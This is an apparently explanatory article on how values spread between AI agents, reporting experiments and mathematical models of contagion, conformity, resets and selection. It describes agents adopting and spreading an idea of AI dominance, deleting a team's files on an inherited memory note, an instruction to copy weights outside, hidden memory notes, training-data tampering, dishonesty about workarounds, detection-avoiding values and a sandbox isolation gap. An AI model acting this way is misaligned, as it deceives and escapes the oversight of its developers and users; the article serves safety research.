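# Which values spread when AI systems influence one another

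## How a value can pass from one AI system to another

A value, as used here, is a lasting tendency to favour some outcomes or actions over others. It passes from one AI system to another when the second system acquires the tendency from the first. This definition does not depend on whether the system has feelings. Observers infer a value from what a system says and does, across enough different situations to rule out a one-off. The passing of values between systems became a practical matter when companies began to run language models as agents, meaning systems with tools and some freedom to act over many steps. Agents now share programming projects, message each other about them, and leave notes for later sessions. New models also learn partly from text that older models produced.

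### Where a value can sit

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. Repeatedly picking one, adding it to the text and running the program again produces a sentence, an essay or working software. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that developers set by training. They feed the model a vast amount of text and slightly adjust the weights, over and over, until its predictions fit the text. Fine-tuning is a later and much smaller round of training on examples chosen to bring out a certain behaviour.

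While a model is in use, its weights normally stay the same, but its context changes. The context is all the text the model has to work from at a given moment. It usually opens with a system prompt, which gives the operator's standing instructions ("you are a coding agent, these are your teammates"), followed by the user's request, any messages and the output of any tools. The context disappears when a session ends, so many agents have a memory file, an ordinary text file that the agent can write to and that the surrounding software makes available next time. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave their agents a second file, SOUL.md, modelled on the popular agent software OpenClaw. The agent can rewrite this file, and its text goes straight into the system prompt.

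A value can be stored in a model's weights or in text. A value in the weights is present in every conversation the model has, and nobody can find it by opening a file. A value in text is easy to read and delete, but an agent that holds it can also paste it into another agent's inbox. A host is an agent that currently holds a value, and a hop is one passage of that value from a host to a new agent.

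### Four channels

The most familiar channel is persuasion. Papadopoulos and colleagues gave six agents a shared coding project, and gave one of them a love of whales and a drive to spread it. (A "mind virus" is an idea engineered to be contagious, as this one was.) That agent could only send direct messages, which it used to tell its teammates about whale culture and ask what they cared about. In one run, without any change to their weights, the others stopped writing cipher functions and took up a whale translation project, which they passed on to each other and recorded in their memory files.

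A saved note can pass a value from one agent to another without any conversation or argument. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated case in which an agent's system prompt led it to regard a team's wiki folder as a danger that someone should delete. The agent had read-only access, so it left a note in persistent memory. The agent in a later session had a neutral system prompt, an unrelated task (saving some code changes) and permission to delete files. It followed the note and deleted the only copy of the team's operating instructions. The note was part of its own memory, which an agent has more reason to trust than a stranger's message.

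Training on another model's outputs passes on values more slowly, and it changes the receiving model's weights. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a small model on answers from a large one, a common practice known as distillation. If the large model flatters its users, its answers will contain flattery, and the small model will tend to learn it. The small model has no opportunity to evaluate the idea and reject it. The developer may not intend the transfer either, since machine-written text is now common in the material that developers collect. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, one agent told a teammate that the idea of AIs as beings with moral standing would stay in future training data even if someone erased or corrected the two of them.

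The last channel is the copying of a whole system or prompt. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which agents modify their own code, test the variants and build the next generation from the successful ones. Each successful variant passes on everything in its code or prompt, including parts that didn't help it succeed. People also copy prompts by hand. Papadopoulos and colleagues think it likely that the vast majority of autonomous agents run with something close to OpenClaw's default SOUL.md, which would mean that a large population shares a few paragraphs written by one project. In Lo and Zhao's mathematical model, when the test that selects variants rewards the wrong behaviour, trying more variants only brings the population to that behaviour sooner, while its measured scores rise.

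Some of the influence between AI systems also passes through people. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) found that strategies first discovered by machines can spread from person to person and last, provided, among other conditions, that people can easily learn them and see that they work. Later models can then learn from what people write down.

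### What selection requires

A value can pass between systems without becoming more common. To become more common, something has to favour it over rival values, and the standard account of when this happens comes from biology. Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect, so fitness is heritable. Godfrey-Smith's *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the idea and offers two reformulations of it.

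As Lewontin points out, the scheme requires neither genes nor scarcity, so it fits AI systems better than one might expect. Any correlation between parent and offspring counts as inheritance, and he lists cultural inheritance among the possibilities. Selection can also occur when resources are plentiful. For example, two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat are still under selection if one divides faster.

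The broth example also applies to values. The fitness of a value is the expected number of later hosts that each present host produces. If two values start with 100 hosts each, and one has fitness 1.5 and the other has fitness 2, then after three rounds the first has about 340 hosts and the second has 800. Both have grown, but the first value's share has dropped from a half to under a third. So when the number of agents is rising quickly, we can tell little about whether a value is gaining share from its number of hosts alone.

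In *Machine Culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues apply the same scheme to ideas. They define culture as information that can affect behaviour and that individuals acquire from one another, and they describe its evolution in terms of variation, transmission and selection. They write mostly about human culture and how machines affect it. The terms need some adjustment for populations of AI systems, but all three have a clear counterpart there.

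Agents vary widely because they run on different models, with different system prompts and different histories in their memory files. Brinkmann and colleagues add that generative models combine what they have learned in new ways. How much variety will remain in the long run is less certain. They cite early evidence of "model collapse", in which repeated training on machine-made text narrows a model's output to very few traits, and they also consider a market dominated by a handful of models.

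The four channels of transmission differ greatly in accuracy. A copy of a set of weights is exact, but when each agent puts a message into its own words, the idea can change as it passes from one agent to the next, which is called drift of content. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that how common a trait becomes among people depends on how faithfully it is passed on as well as on how many choose it, and the same is true of AI systems. The Price equation, an accounting identity from evolutionary biology, separates these two contributions. An animal's offspring inherit its genes but not the habits it picked up in life, whereas an agent can learn something and have it in the memory file, ready to pass on, the next day. Lo and Zhao call this Lamarckian evolution. In their model, it removes a bottleneck for populations that would otherwise rely on selection alone and have to wait for the few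 individuals that already behave well to multiply, which can take arbitrarily long if they are rare enough.

Brinkmann and colleagues define selection as a change in how common a trait is, caused by some traits being adopted more than others. Developers, users and AI agents can all do the selecting. Developers select when they train a model on human ratings of its answers, and the results can surprise them. Brinkmann and colleagues mention chatbots that expressed stronger political views and a stronger wish to avoid shutdown after such training. Users select when they choose one product over another for its price or helpfulness. AI agents select when they keep one note and ignore another. Brinkmann and colleagues divide the habits that guide human learners into those based on an idea's content and those based on who holds it or how many do. The AI counterparts are content bias (adopting an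 idea for its content), conformity (adopting what most others hold) and success bias (copying whoever scores or earns most).

Each of the three conditions has to be shown separately. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), researchers built small language models that copy themselves and pass on changes, but they still had to test for selection. Their first model copied itself so well that selection had nothing to improve, so they deliberately built a poor copier to see whether it would get better.

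*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies the three conditions for natural selection to whole AI agents, which compete on being accurate, cheap or self-preserving. The conditions can also apply to the values that agents carry, and selection may favor a value at one level while working against it at the other. Lewontin describes a mould in which abnormal particles crowd out the normal ones inside a mixed cell. A cell left with only the abnormal kind dies, so the mixture persists. A value that spreads among a company's agents but ruins their work could be limited in a similar way, because customers can drop the whole system.

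### Self-propagating and misaligned are different properties

A self-propagating value is one that leads its holder to act in ways that make other systems adopt it. An aligned value is one that a system's developers intended and its users would endorse. These properties are distinct, and a value can have either without the other, although discussions of this subject often treat self-propagating values as bad by definition.

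Most of the behaviour developers intend is aligned and does nothing to spread itself. Das and colleagues ran a control in which an agent at a bank's fraud desk had no misaligned instructions. It looked into a suspicious payment, found that the customer had recently moved house, and cleared the flag. None of this recruits other agents. Plenty of bad behaviour doesn't spread itself either. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug does damage even if no other agent learns of it.

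People worry about values that are both misaligned and self-propagating. One idea Papadopoulos and colleagues tested was that AI systems should dominate humans. Agents that adopted it stopped their assigned work, pressed the idea on their teammates and wrote scripts to keep it in place.

An aligned value can also spread. In another condition, Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short warning to an agent's SOUL.md about patterns of thought that try to spread themselves, and asked the agent to help stop them. Warned agents resisted almost completely. In many cases they also talked the other agent out of the idea it was carrying, and that agent then rewrote its own file. One rewritten file included instructions to consult other agents when unsure and to prefer scepticism over efficiency. Here the value passed only once, from one agent to another, and a long chain of such transfers would be stronger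 evidence. Something similar happened through notes in one of the memory experiments by Das and colleagues. An agent in an intermediate session found an inherited instruction to copy the model's weights to an outside machine. It added an alert to the memory labelling the instruction malicious, and agents in later sessions stopped acting on it.

The whale case is harder to classify. Papadopoulos and colleagues class it as benign, and a love of whales harms no one. But someone who wanted a software toolkit got a plan for underwater microphones instead. A value can be harmless and still be misaligned, in the sense that the people in charge did not ask for it.

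Some models instead object to self-replication itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to pass on one message on the grounds that a self-replicating mechanism is unsafe even when its current content is benign, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted even harmless payloads. A decent argument for this policy is that content drifts from hop to hop while the instruction to pass it on may survive, so an agent that forwards something harmless cannot know what the tenth recipient will get. The drawback is that an agent that applied the policy strictly would also have to withhold warnings.

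Whether a value is self-propagating can also depend on the situation. Das and colleagues distinguish their case from messages that are partly meant to be passed on. The agent trying to get rid of the wiki did not aim to convert anyone. It wrote to its successor only because it lacked the permissions to delete the folder itself. With those permissions, it would have deleted the folder and passed on no value. A value can also have high fitness without being self-propagating. If users prefer a model that agrees with them, developers may train its successors to do the same, even if the model never tries to influence another system.

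### Passing on words, adopting a goal, acting on it

"The idea spread" can mean at least three things, and experiments that measure one of them do not automatically measure the others.

Agents can pass on the wording of a message without passing on its goal. Papadopoulos and colleagues followed one message that originally told agents they depended on American civilisation for their existence. After several transfers, agents were still passing on a version of it, but that version was about their dependence on Linux and a common type of processor. To find out whether an agent held the original view, the researchers had to ask it questions that an agent with that view would answer differently.

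An agent can also act without passing anything on. A few agents with the warning in their files agreed to do what a message asked but declined to forward it, which ended the chain. A single action also doesn't prove that the agent has adopted a goal. An agent that runs an installation script because a colleague described it as standard procedure has followed an instruction, and may never do anything similar again.

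An agent can write down a goal that then has no effect. When Das and colleagues removed the memory tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote its goal into an ordinary file in all 20 test scenarios, but a later session acted on it in only 6. Often the later agent never opened the file. Das and colleagues therefore count a success only when the first agent has recorded the goal and the second has made a specific tool call that carries it out.

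These measures don't show whether a value gains on its rivals. That requires comparing fitness, the number of later hosts a value leaves per present host, across a population. The question is which values are fitter than their competitors when AI systems influence one another through messages, notes, training data and copying, and when developers, users and the agents themselves all have some say in what persists. In particular, would values that lead their hosts to spread them displace the values developers intended, enough to change what the agents do?

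## Mathematical models of competing values

### The Price equation

The Price equation splits the change in a value's share into a part due to how many copies its hosts leave and a part due to changes made in copying. Price (1970) derived it for genes in *Selection and Covariance* and added that it also applies to selection unrelated to genes. For example, if students with higher IQs are more likely to pass a course, the equation gives the difference between the mean IQ of those who enrol and the mean IQ of those who pass. A second term accounts for any change in the students' IQs during the course.

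To apply it to values, let z be 1 for an agent that holds the value (a host) and 0 for an agent that doesn't. The average of z, written z̄, is the share of agents that are hosts. Let w be the number of copies an agent leaves in the next round, and w̄ the average of w. A copy can be a duplicated system, a later session that reads the agent's memory file, or another agent that took over its values in conversation. Let Δz be the average z of an agent's copies minus the agent's own z, so a host has a Δz of −1/3 if a third of its copies lack the value. E is the average over all present agents.

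In the next round each agent counts as many times as it has copies, which makes the new share E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. Subtracting the old share gives

change in z̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

where Cov(w, z), the covariance of w and z, is E(wz) − w̄z̄. It is positive when hosts leave more copies than the average agent.

For example, a population of ten agents might include two hosts. If hosts leave an average of 1.5 copies each and the others leave 1, the next round has 3 + 8 = 11 agents, and w̄ is 1.1. E(wz) is 0.3 and w̄z̄ is 0.22, so the covariance is 0.08. If copying is faithful, the second term is zero and the hosts' share rises by 0.08/1.1, or 7.3 percentage points, from 20% to 27.3%. Counting the agents directly gives the same answer, since three of the eleven are now hosts.

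If a third of the hosts' copies lose the value, the second term becomes −0.1/1.1, or −9.1 points, and the share falls to 18.2%. This happens even though there are still two hosts and each still left 50% more copies than each non-host.

In this example, the value breaks even when about 27% of its hosts' copies lose it. This threshold falls as the value spreads, because the hosts increasingly compete with each other and their advantage over the average shrinks. If 10% of their copies lose the value in every round, its share rises to 70% and stops there, and if 20% do, it stops at 40%. A value that strongly promotes its own spread can therefore do worse than one that promotes it less but survives paraphrase better.

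Price thought the covariance form was no better for numerical calculation but much better for reasoning. He suggested testing any evolutionary story by picturing a scatter plot of number of offspring against the trait, and asking whether the line through the points would really have a slope. His examples include stories about why parrots mimic and why dolphins play. The same check works on stories about AI values, because a value may be vivid, alarming or much discussed even if its hosts leave no more copies than others do.

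The two terms also determine whether selection must make a population better at reproducing. If we substitute fitness for z, the first term becomes the variance of fitness divided by its mean, which can't be negative. Mean fitness therefore never falls when copying is faithful, a result known as Fisher's fundamental theorem. In the example above, mean fitness rises from 1.1 to 1.136 with faithful copying but drops to 1.091 with lossy copying, because the second term then outweighs the first.

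In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) argues that AI systems that design their own successors will be very far from the faithful case, because one round of redesign can change almost everything. In his model, humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants get, but they don't control which descendants a program designs. Mean fitness therefore need not rise. For example, it declines in a line of programs where each designs a single successor slightly worse than itself. Harris rules this out by assuming that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed minimum chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. Under these assumptions, the population concentrates on the highest fitness it can reach.

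Which values spread therefore depends on what the humans reward. If a program can gain resources both by being useful and by deceiving the people who evaluate it, and the two gains add up, the model selects for both usefulness and deception. Harris suggests allocating resources by objective performance on a well-defined task, which leaves less room for deceiving a judge. His model covers the copying of whole systems but not persuasion, because it doesn't include communication between AIs.

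### Content bias

The Price equation needs new figures for w in every round. To predict a value's share over many rounds, we need an assumption about why agents adopt one value and drop another. The standard assumptions come from Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981) and Boyd and Richerson's *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), two books on human culture.

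The simplest is content bias. Let p be the share of agents that hold the value, and suppose that in each round every agent meets one other agent at random. A non-host that meets a host adopts the value with probability a. A host that meets a non-host drops it with probability c. The chance that an agent is a non-host meeting a host is p(1−p), and the chance that it is a host meeting a non-host is the same. The share in the next round, p', is therefore

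p' = p + Bp(1−p), with B = a − c

B runs from −1 to 1. When it is positive, the value spreads from any starting share above zero until everyone holds it.

Only the difference between a and c affects the expected path. *Chapter 3 Biased transmission*, part of a textbook on simulating cultural change, illustrates this with 10,000 simulated individuals, 1% of whom start with the favoured trait. The trait took over in much the same way when a was 0.1 and c was 0 as when a was 0.6 and c was 0.5, although the runs varied more in the second case. For AI agents, this means that gullibility alone doesn't favour any particular value. Agents that believe nearly anything other agents tell them will pick up a strange goal easily but also lose it easily, so the danger comes from a value that is easier to talk agents into than out of.

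The share of hosts follows an S-shaped curve over time. The factor p(1−p) makes the spread slow at first, because few agents meet a host, and slow again at the end, because few non-hosts remain. With B at 0.1, a value that starts at 1% takes about 48 rounds to reach half the population and nearly as many again to reach 99%.

Henrich (2001), in *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations*, argues from the shape of adoption curves that people change their behaviour mainly by copying one another. If each person judged a new practice alone, by trial and error, adoption would be fastest on the first day, when the most people have yet to switch, and would slow from then on. Instead, most of the adoption curves in a literature of more than 3,000 studies are S-shaped.

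The same contrast could help distinguish contagion from independent discovery, which are commonly confused in AI populations. A thousand agents that run on the same model may all reach the same odd conclusion without communicating. If the share of agents holding that conclusion jumps right after a model update and then levels off, that looks like independent discovery, while a slow start followed by acceleration looks more like contagion. The curve's shape is only a clue, because later work found other processes that also produce S-curves, as *Chapter 3 Biased transmission* notes.

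Besides the appeal of an idea, Henrich's B includes the tendency to copy successful people, even in details such as the cologne a basketball star wears. A value could therefore have a positive B among agents that copy high scorers even if it had nothing to do with the scores.

### Conformity and the takeoff share

Under content bias alone, one host is enough to start a takeover, chance aside. Conformity changes this. Suppose 70% of a population holds a trait. As the tutorial *Model 5* explains, a learner without any bias adopts that trait with a probability of exactly 70%, and a conformist does so with a higher probability. The usual formula is

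p' = p + Dp(1−p)(2p−1)

where D, between 0 and 1, is the strength of conformity. The factor 2p−1 is negative below one half and positive above it, so minorities shrink and majorities grow. With D at 0.3, a share of 70% rises to 72.5% in one round, and a share of 30% falls to 27.5%.

A simple copying rule produces this formula. An agent looks at three others, picked at random, and adopts whatever at least two of them hold. The chance that at least two of the three are hosts is p³ + 3p²(1−p), which equals p + p(1−p)(2p−1), the formula with D equal to 1. An agent that follows this rule 30% of the time, and otherwise copies one agent at random, has a D of 0.3. If agents look at more than three others, the exact curve differs, but majorities still gain.

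A favoured but rare value faces both forces at once. Adding them gives

p' = p + p(1−p)[B + D(2p−1)]

When p is close to zero, the bracket is close to B − D. The value can therefore invade from rarity only if B is greater than D. Otherwise it shrinks until something else carries it past the share at which the bracket equals zero:

p = (1 − B/D)/2

With B at 0.1 and D at 0.3, the threshold is one third. If 30% of agents hold the value, the bracketed term is −0.02 and the value's share shrinks. At 40%, the term is +0.04 and the value eventually takes over. A value held by only one agent in a hundred is unlikely to spread, since its share tends to shrink by nearly a fifth per round.

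Henrich derives the same threshold and calls it the takeoff frequency. He connects it with the practice of paying people to adopt an innovation until it can spread on its own, often once 20 to 30% of potential adopters have it. In the formula above, those figures correspond to a content bias between 40 and 60% as strong as conformity. Conformity also explains slow starts. Hybrid corn, for example, took nine years to reach 20% of farmers in two Iowa communities and only six more to reach 99%.

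Conformity protects whatever values the majority already holds. If most agents start with the values their developers intended, a self-propagating value can displace them only if the content bias in its favor is stronger than the agents' conformity or if it starts above the threshold. Once the rival value has a majority, conformity stops protecting the intended values and makes the rival harder to remove. The experiments on groups of agents address how far language models actually conform.

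A value can begin above the threshold in at least two ways. First, agents conform to the agents they can see, so the share that matters may be local. Two agents that hold the value are a negligible share of a thousand, but if both work in the same team of five, they make up 40% of it. Second, someone can launch several hundred agents from one prompt, which immediately gives that prompt's values a large share without persuading anyone. Human adopters, such as the farmers who took up hybrid corn, can't be copied this way, so thresholds estimated from human populations may offer less protection among agents.

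### Removing hosts

Human culture has no equivalent of a developer who can wipe a mind and start it again. The following equation adds this to the content-bias model. It is an illustration, with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to real agents:

dp/dt = (a − c)p(1−p) − rp

Here dp/dt is the speed at which the share changes. The letters a and c are now rates per day. Contact with hosts converts non-hosts at rate a, and contact with non-hosts converts hosts back at rate c. Developers reset hosts to a state without the value at rate r. If r is 0.1 per day, a host lasts ten days on average before developers reset it.

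When the value is rare, 1−p is almost 1, and the equation reduces to dp/dt ≈ (a − c − r)p. The value spreads only if

a − c > r

If it does spread, it stops where conversion and removal balance. Setting dp/dt to zero and dividing by p gives (a − c)(1−p) = r, so the resting share is

p = 1 − r/(a − c)

Suppose a is 0.5 and c is 0.2. With r at 0.1, the value at first doubles about every three and a half days and levels off at two thirds of the population. With r at 0.2, it at first doubles about every seven days and levels off at one third. With r at 0.3 or above, it dies out. Developers can therefore eliminate a value without finding every host, as long as they remove hosts faster than hosts make net converts. If removal falls even slightly short of that rate, some hosts will remain however long the clean-up continues.

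In this model, wiping every agent's memory at rate r has the same effect on p as finding and wiping only the hosts at that rate, because resetting an agent that never held the value changes nothing. Developers therefore don't need to know which agents are hosts, but wiping every agent also erases all the useful memory.

The effect of a reset depends, however, on what it restores. If the value is in the model's weights, or in a default file that the software loads into every new agent, a reset gives the value to agents that lacked it. The last term then changes from −rp to +r(1−p) and pushes the share towards 100%. This helps developers who write the defaults carefully, because each reset restores the values they intended. But resets would also spread any other value that got into a default file.

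Conformity makes removal more effective. With B = 0.1 and D = 0.3 as before, now read as daily rates, resetting hosts at a daily rate of r = 0.05 raises the takeoff share from one third to one half. A value that passes this threshold settles at 83% instead of taking over completely. Once r exceeds about 0.067, the value cannot persist even if it starts with a large majority. So if agents conform, a modest increase in r can eliminate a value that had looked securely established.

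A self-propagating value may raise its r as well as its a. An agent that keeps messaging its colleagues about a cause converts more of them but is also easier to detect. Suppose a quiet value has an a − c of 0.3 and an r of 0.1, and a loud one has an a − c of 0.6 and an r of 0.5. The loud value gains converts twice as fast, but when rare it grows half as fast (0.1 per day against 0.2). On its own, it would level off at 17%, compared with 67% for the quiet one. The comparison changes if the loud value also leads its hosts to avoid detection. The model treats a, c and r as fixed, but in practice both hosts and developers would try to change them.

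### When a chain of hops continues

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, use methods from epidemiology, which track individual hosts, to study how unsafe strategies spread between agent sessions. Each session is susceptible, exposed (it has received the unsafe material but not acted on it), infected or recovered. A session recovers when the agent corrects itself or a developer resets it, but it can catch the strategy again.

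In the simplest version, where all agents are alike, the condition is

R₀ = dq > 1

R₀ is the expected number of new hosts that one host creates in a population where nobody else holds the strategy yet. It equals d × q, where d is the number of times a host hands material to other sessions before it recovers, and q is the probability that a recipient takes up the strategy. Suppose a host hands over work twice a day and lasts two days, so d is 4. If q is 0.2, R₀ is 0.8, and a chain that starts with one host will reach five sessions on average, including the first, before it ends. If q is 0.3, R₀ is 1.2 and the chain can go on indefinitely. If q stays at 0.3 but hosts last only one day, R₀ falls to 0.6.

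This agrees with the reset model. If hosts never talk each other out of the value (c = 0), then a is the handover rate times q, and the condition a > r is the same as dq > 1. The epidemic version also accounts for chance. Even with an R₀ of 1.2, about two chains in three die out on their own if each host makes converts independently and at random, because the first few hosts may convert no one. In the simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a few agents did most of the spreading.

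A population with different types of agents needs a more general calculation. Suppose each infected coding agent passes a strategy to two reviewing agents, each infected reviewer passes it to 0.6 coding agents on average, and neither type infects its own. Every two hops then multiply the number of infected coding agents by 1.2, so the chain continues even though each reviewer infects fewer than one agent on average. Wu and colleagues handle such cases with a table of how many new hosts of each type a host of any given type produces. The chain can continue if the table's overall growth factor per hop exceeds one, and here it is about 1.1.

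R₀ among real agents is unknown. Wu and colleagues measured something close to q in 20 test scenarios. Agents in four model setups took a prohibited action in 0 to 5% of ordinary tasks, but in 40 to 95% of tasks where the researchers told them to continue half-finished unsafe work written by a modified model. If agents passed such work on as readily as they carried it out, each host would need only about 1 to 2.5 handovers on average to keep a chain going. But the experiment didn't test whether agents pass the work on, and the prepared work may be more persuasive than what agents send each other in practice.

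There is also evidence that d can be higher than designers intend. Wu and colleagues examined software that runs many AI evaluations side by side and is supposed to isolate them from one another. Using one common tool in its default setup, they placed a file in one environment and read it from another after supplying the address. Turning off the receiving environment's network prevented this.

A value with an R₀ above one can keep spreading, but it may still lose share to a fitter rival. Epidemic models also tend to treat uninfected agents as passive, whereas agents with values of their own can argue back, as the warned agents did in the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues. The reset model represents this resistance with c.

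### Change without selection

All the models so far assume that a recipient either gets the value or doesn't. Critics object that people seldom copy ideas but reconstruct them from fragments, and that the result leans towards what their minds find natural. Henrich and Boyd (2002), who defend the selection models, quote the anthropologist Dan Sperber's charge that such models rest on "a serious distortion of the relevant facts". Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, describe the two camps as a Californian school, which emphasises selection, and a Parisian school, which emphasises transformation and whose theory is called cultural attraction theory.

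Attractors are the forms that ideas tend to move towards, although Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, found four different uses of the word. For example, when Hawaiian speakers adopt an English word, b and f both become p, and many other consonants become k. Each speaker adjusts the word in the same way, rather than choosing among competing versions of it.

Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021), in *Culture without copying or selection*, tested whether a shared tendency to change ideas towards the same version is enough to hold a culture together. They scattered 100 items at random over a square, with each position representing a possible version of an idea. In each round, 100 new items replaced the old ones. Each new item started from the position of an old item chosen at random, so there was no selection. It then moved, usually towards the centre, and moved further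 if it had started further out. The whole population gathered at the centre and stayed there. When the items moved by small random errors instead, the population wandered without end unless the researchers added selection for items near the centre.

In the Price equation, attraction is part of the second term. Suppose every agent leaves exactly one copy, so the covariance is zero. In each restatement, 10% of the hosts' copies lose a value and 30% of the other agents' copies acquire it, because of the underlying model's biases. If 20% of agents hold the value at the start, its share rises to 42%, then 55%, then 63%, and settles at 75%. It would settle at the same share if every agent held the value at the start, or if none did. Under content bias, by contrast, a value that no agent holds stays at zero. Attraction can therefore make a value dominant even if no agent tries to spread it or prefers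 it when choosing between messages, and deleting every instance of the value would reduce its share only temporarily.

For agents, the bias can come from the model's training, but *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (2015) stresses that the factors behind attraction include the surroundings as well as the mind. For example, a tool in an agent's surroundings that shortens every memory note to a hundred words would create a bias, since it would tend to remove qualifications.

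Acerbi and colleagues modelled a mix of faithful copying and attraction, with no selection and with attraction more likely near the centre. Smaller copying errors made attraction more common, because an item that had come close to the centre was less likely to move away again. This result depends on some chance of transformation in each round. Exact copying of a file or a set of weights involves none, so attraction should have more influence on values passed on through messages and summaries than on values duplicated exactly.

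Their last model suggests a way to tell selection from attraction. Under selection, a population that starts far from its resting point approaches it in small, steady steps, and large populations reach it sooner than small ones. Under attraction, the first few restatements change the content a lot, later ones hardly change it at all, and population size makes no difference. Anyone with the message logs of a large group of agents could check for both patterns.

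The two schools are compatible. Lewens's *Cultural selection* draws on both in its explanations, and their equations are easy to combine. If a share m of hosts lose a value through restatement in each round, the loss enters the content-bias formula as −mp, the same form as removal by developers. Suppose hosts win over non-hosts with a net advantage of 0.3 per round, but 40% of restatements omit the instruction to spread the idea. The self-propagating version then dies out even if no one resets any agents. If only 10% of restatements omit the instruction, that version settles at about two thirds of the population.

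## The argument that self-propagating values will win, and its critics

The equations for competing values apply to a love of whales as well as to a plan to take over a company, so they cannot tell us which values will have the advantage in practice. Several writers on AI safety argue that long-term goals will have it, because an agent that wants something far in the future has a use for helpers. The argument has four premises:

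1. Some AI agents will come to hold long-term goals that their developers did not intend.
2. A long-term goal gives the agent that holds it a reason to recruit other agents.
3. Agents have channels through which they can recruit.
4. Developers and other agents remove such goals too slowly to offset the recruiting.

If all four claims are true, such goals become common. This conclusion depends heavily on the claim about removal, which is equivalent to a − c > r.

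Kokotajlo's *What if memes are common in highly capable minds* (2020) made an early form of this argument. It compared memes, ideas that pass from one mind to another, to the crews of sailing ships. Knowing whether a ship is crewed by merchants or pirates helps more in predicting where it will go next than knowing the size of its hold. If AIs are like this, an AI may have no stable goal, and its behaviour may depend on ideas it encounters after release, which its developers can't foresee. A commenter objected that AIs need not be as full of memes as people are. Kokotajlo replied that the post was only about what would follow if they were.

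*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Mallen's 2025 post for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, describes the mechanism more specifically. Mallen imagines an AI that in some situations realises it dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. Usually it does nothing worse than replace some filler text with more pleasant filler. Occasionally, though, it writes a note in a memory bank that humans can't read, so that later instances of the model will care more about the issue. The concern could eventually become strong enough to motivate secret tampering with the training data of future models. Mallen adds that the AI's motives might be justifiable.

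### Long-term goals

The argument can work even if a model leaves training without a dangerous goal. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026) argues that a mostly benign model might form one in use, for example when someone gives it an unusually ambitious task. Tests before release could easily miss this. Suppose the goal appears in one task in a million. A developer that tests the model on 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but once customers have run ten million tasks, about ten agents will have held it.

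The post predicts that the spread of values during deployment will become dangerous at lower levels of capability than deceptive alignment, in which a model hides bad goals throughout training. A model that forms its goal after training has already passed most of the audits that a deceptive model would have to get past while hiding its goals.

So far, the misbehaviour that developers have documented mostly serves the task at hand. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, found that the model sometimes ignored instructions to get around technical obstacles, but found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic had also checked its training tasks for two features that might teach such goals: rewards for changing the world beyond the task, and situations where gaining power helps to get a high score. No task scored highly on both. When Anthropic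 later investigated incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests, it found that the models tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Such an agent can do serious damage, but it has no obvious use for successors once the task is over.

These findings are weaker evidence against a goal that appears once in a million tasks, but monitoring of actual use can detect behavior that rare. Anthropic's monitors found that Mythos Preview was dishonest about its workarounds, or tried to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of completions (two in a million). Similar monitoring would strongly support the premise if it found agents that kept pursuing an aim after the task had ended, or that returned to it during unrelated work.

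### Reasons to recruit

The claim that a long-term goal gives an agent a reason to recruit rests partly on logic. An agent's session ends, so a goal that extends beyond it needs another agent to carry it on. Redwood Research calls ambitious long-term goals "sticky" because each new agent that shares the goal adds to the labour available for it. An agent whose only goal is to get its code to pass a test this afternoon gains nothing if another agent adopts that goal next month.

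But a long-term goal can also give its holder a reason to keep quiet, because recruiting others exposes it. The Anthropic report considers a model that decides it can't risk getting caught, so it does nothing, or does only what will go unnoticed for many months. This is the trade-off between quiet and loud values from the reset model. We can't settle it by logic alone, but we can learn more by giving agents a long-term goal without telling them to spread it, and seeing whether they try to pass it on. In the study by Das and colleagues, the agent that wanted its team's wiki deleted did pass its goal on, but only because it lacked the permissions to act alone.

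A goal might also spread without any such reasoning. In the last of three posts called "Machines vs Memes" (2022), Farlow, Rush and Ceruti argue that power-seeking could spread by imitation. They define a power-seeking agent as one that acts to keep as many future options open as possible. An observer can copy only what it is able to do, so an agent with a wall on its left can't copy "always go left". An agent with many open options could behave in more ways, so an observer is more likely to find something it can copy. The behaviour it copies will tend to avoid dead ends, such as getting shut down. Farlow and colleagues conclude that this tendency could outlast the agent that introduced it.

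This argument has a gap, because an observer sees what an agent does, and an agent that keeps a hundred options open doesn't necessarily display a hundred behaviours. Farlow and colleagues also leave the observer's rewards out of this step, although they say those rewards determine what it chooses to imitate. Redwood Research describes a simpler form of imitation, in which an agent finds bad behaviour in a shared codebase and continues it.

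### Channels

Both sides accept that agents can influence each other. They disagree about how much influence can spread and which agents it can reach. When Mallen wrote, there were no clear examples of misaligned values spreading through long-term memory, but researchers have since shown goals passing through it in simulated tests.

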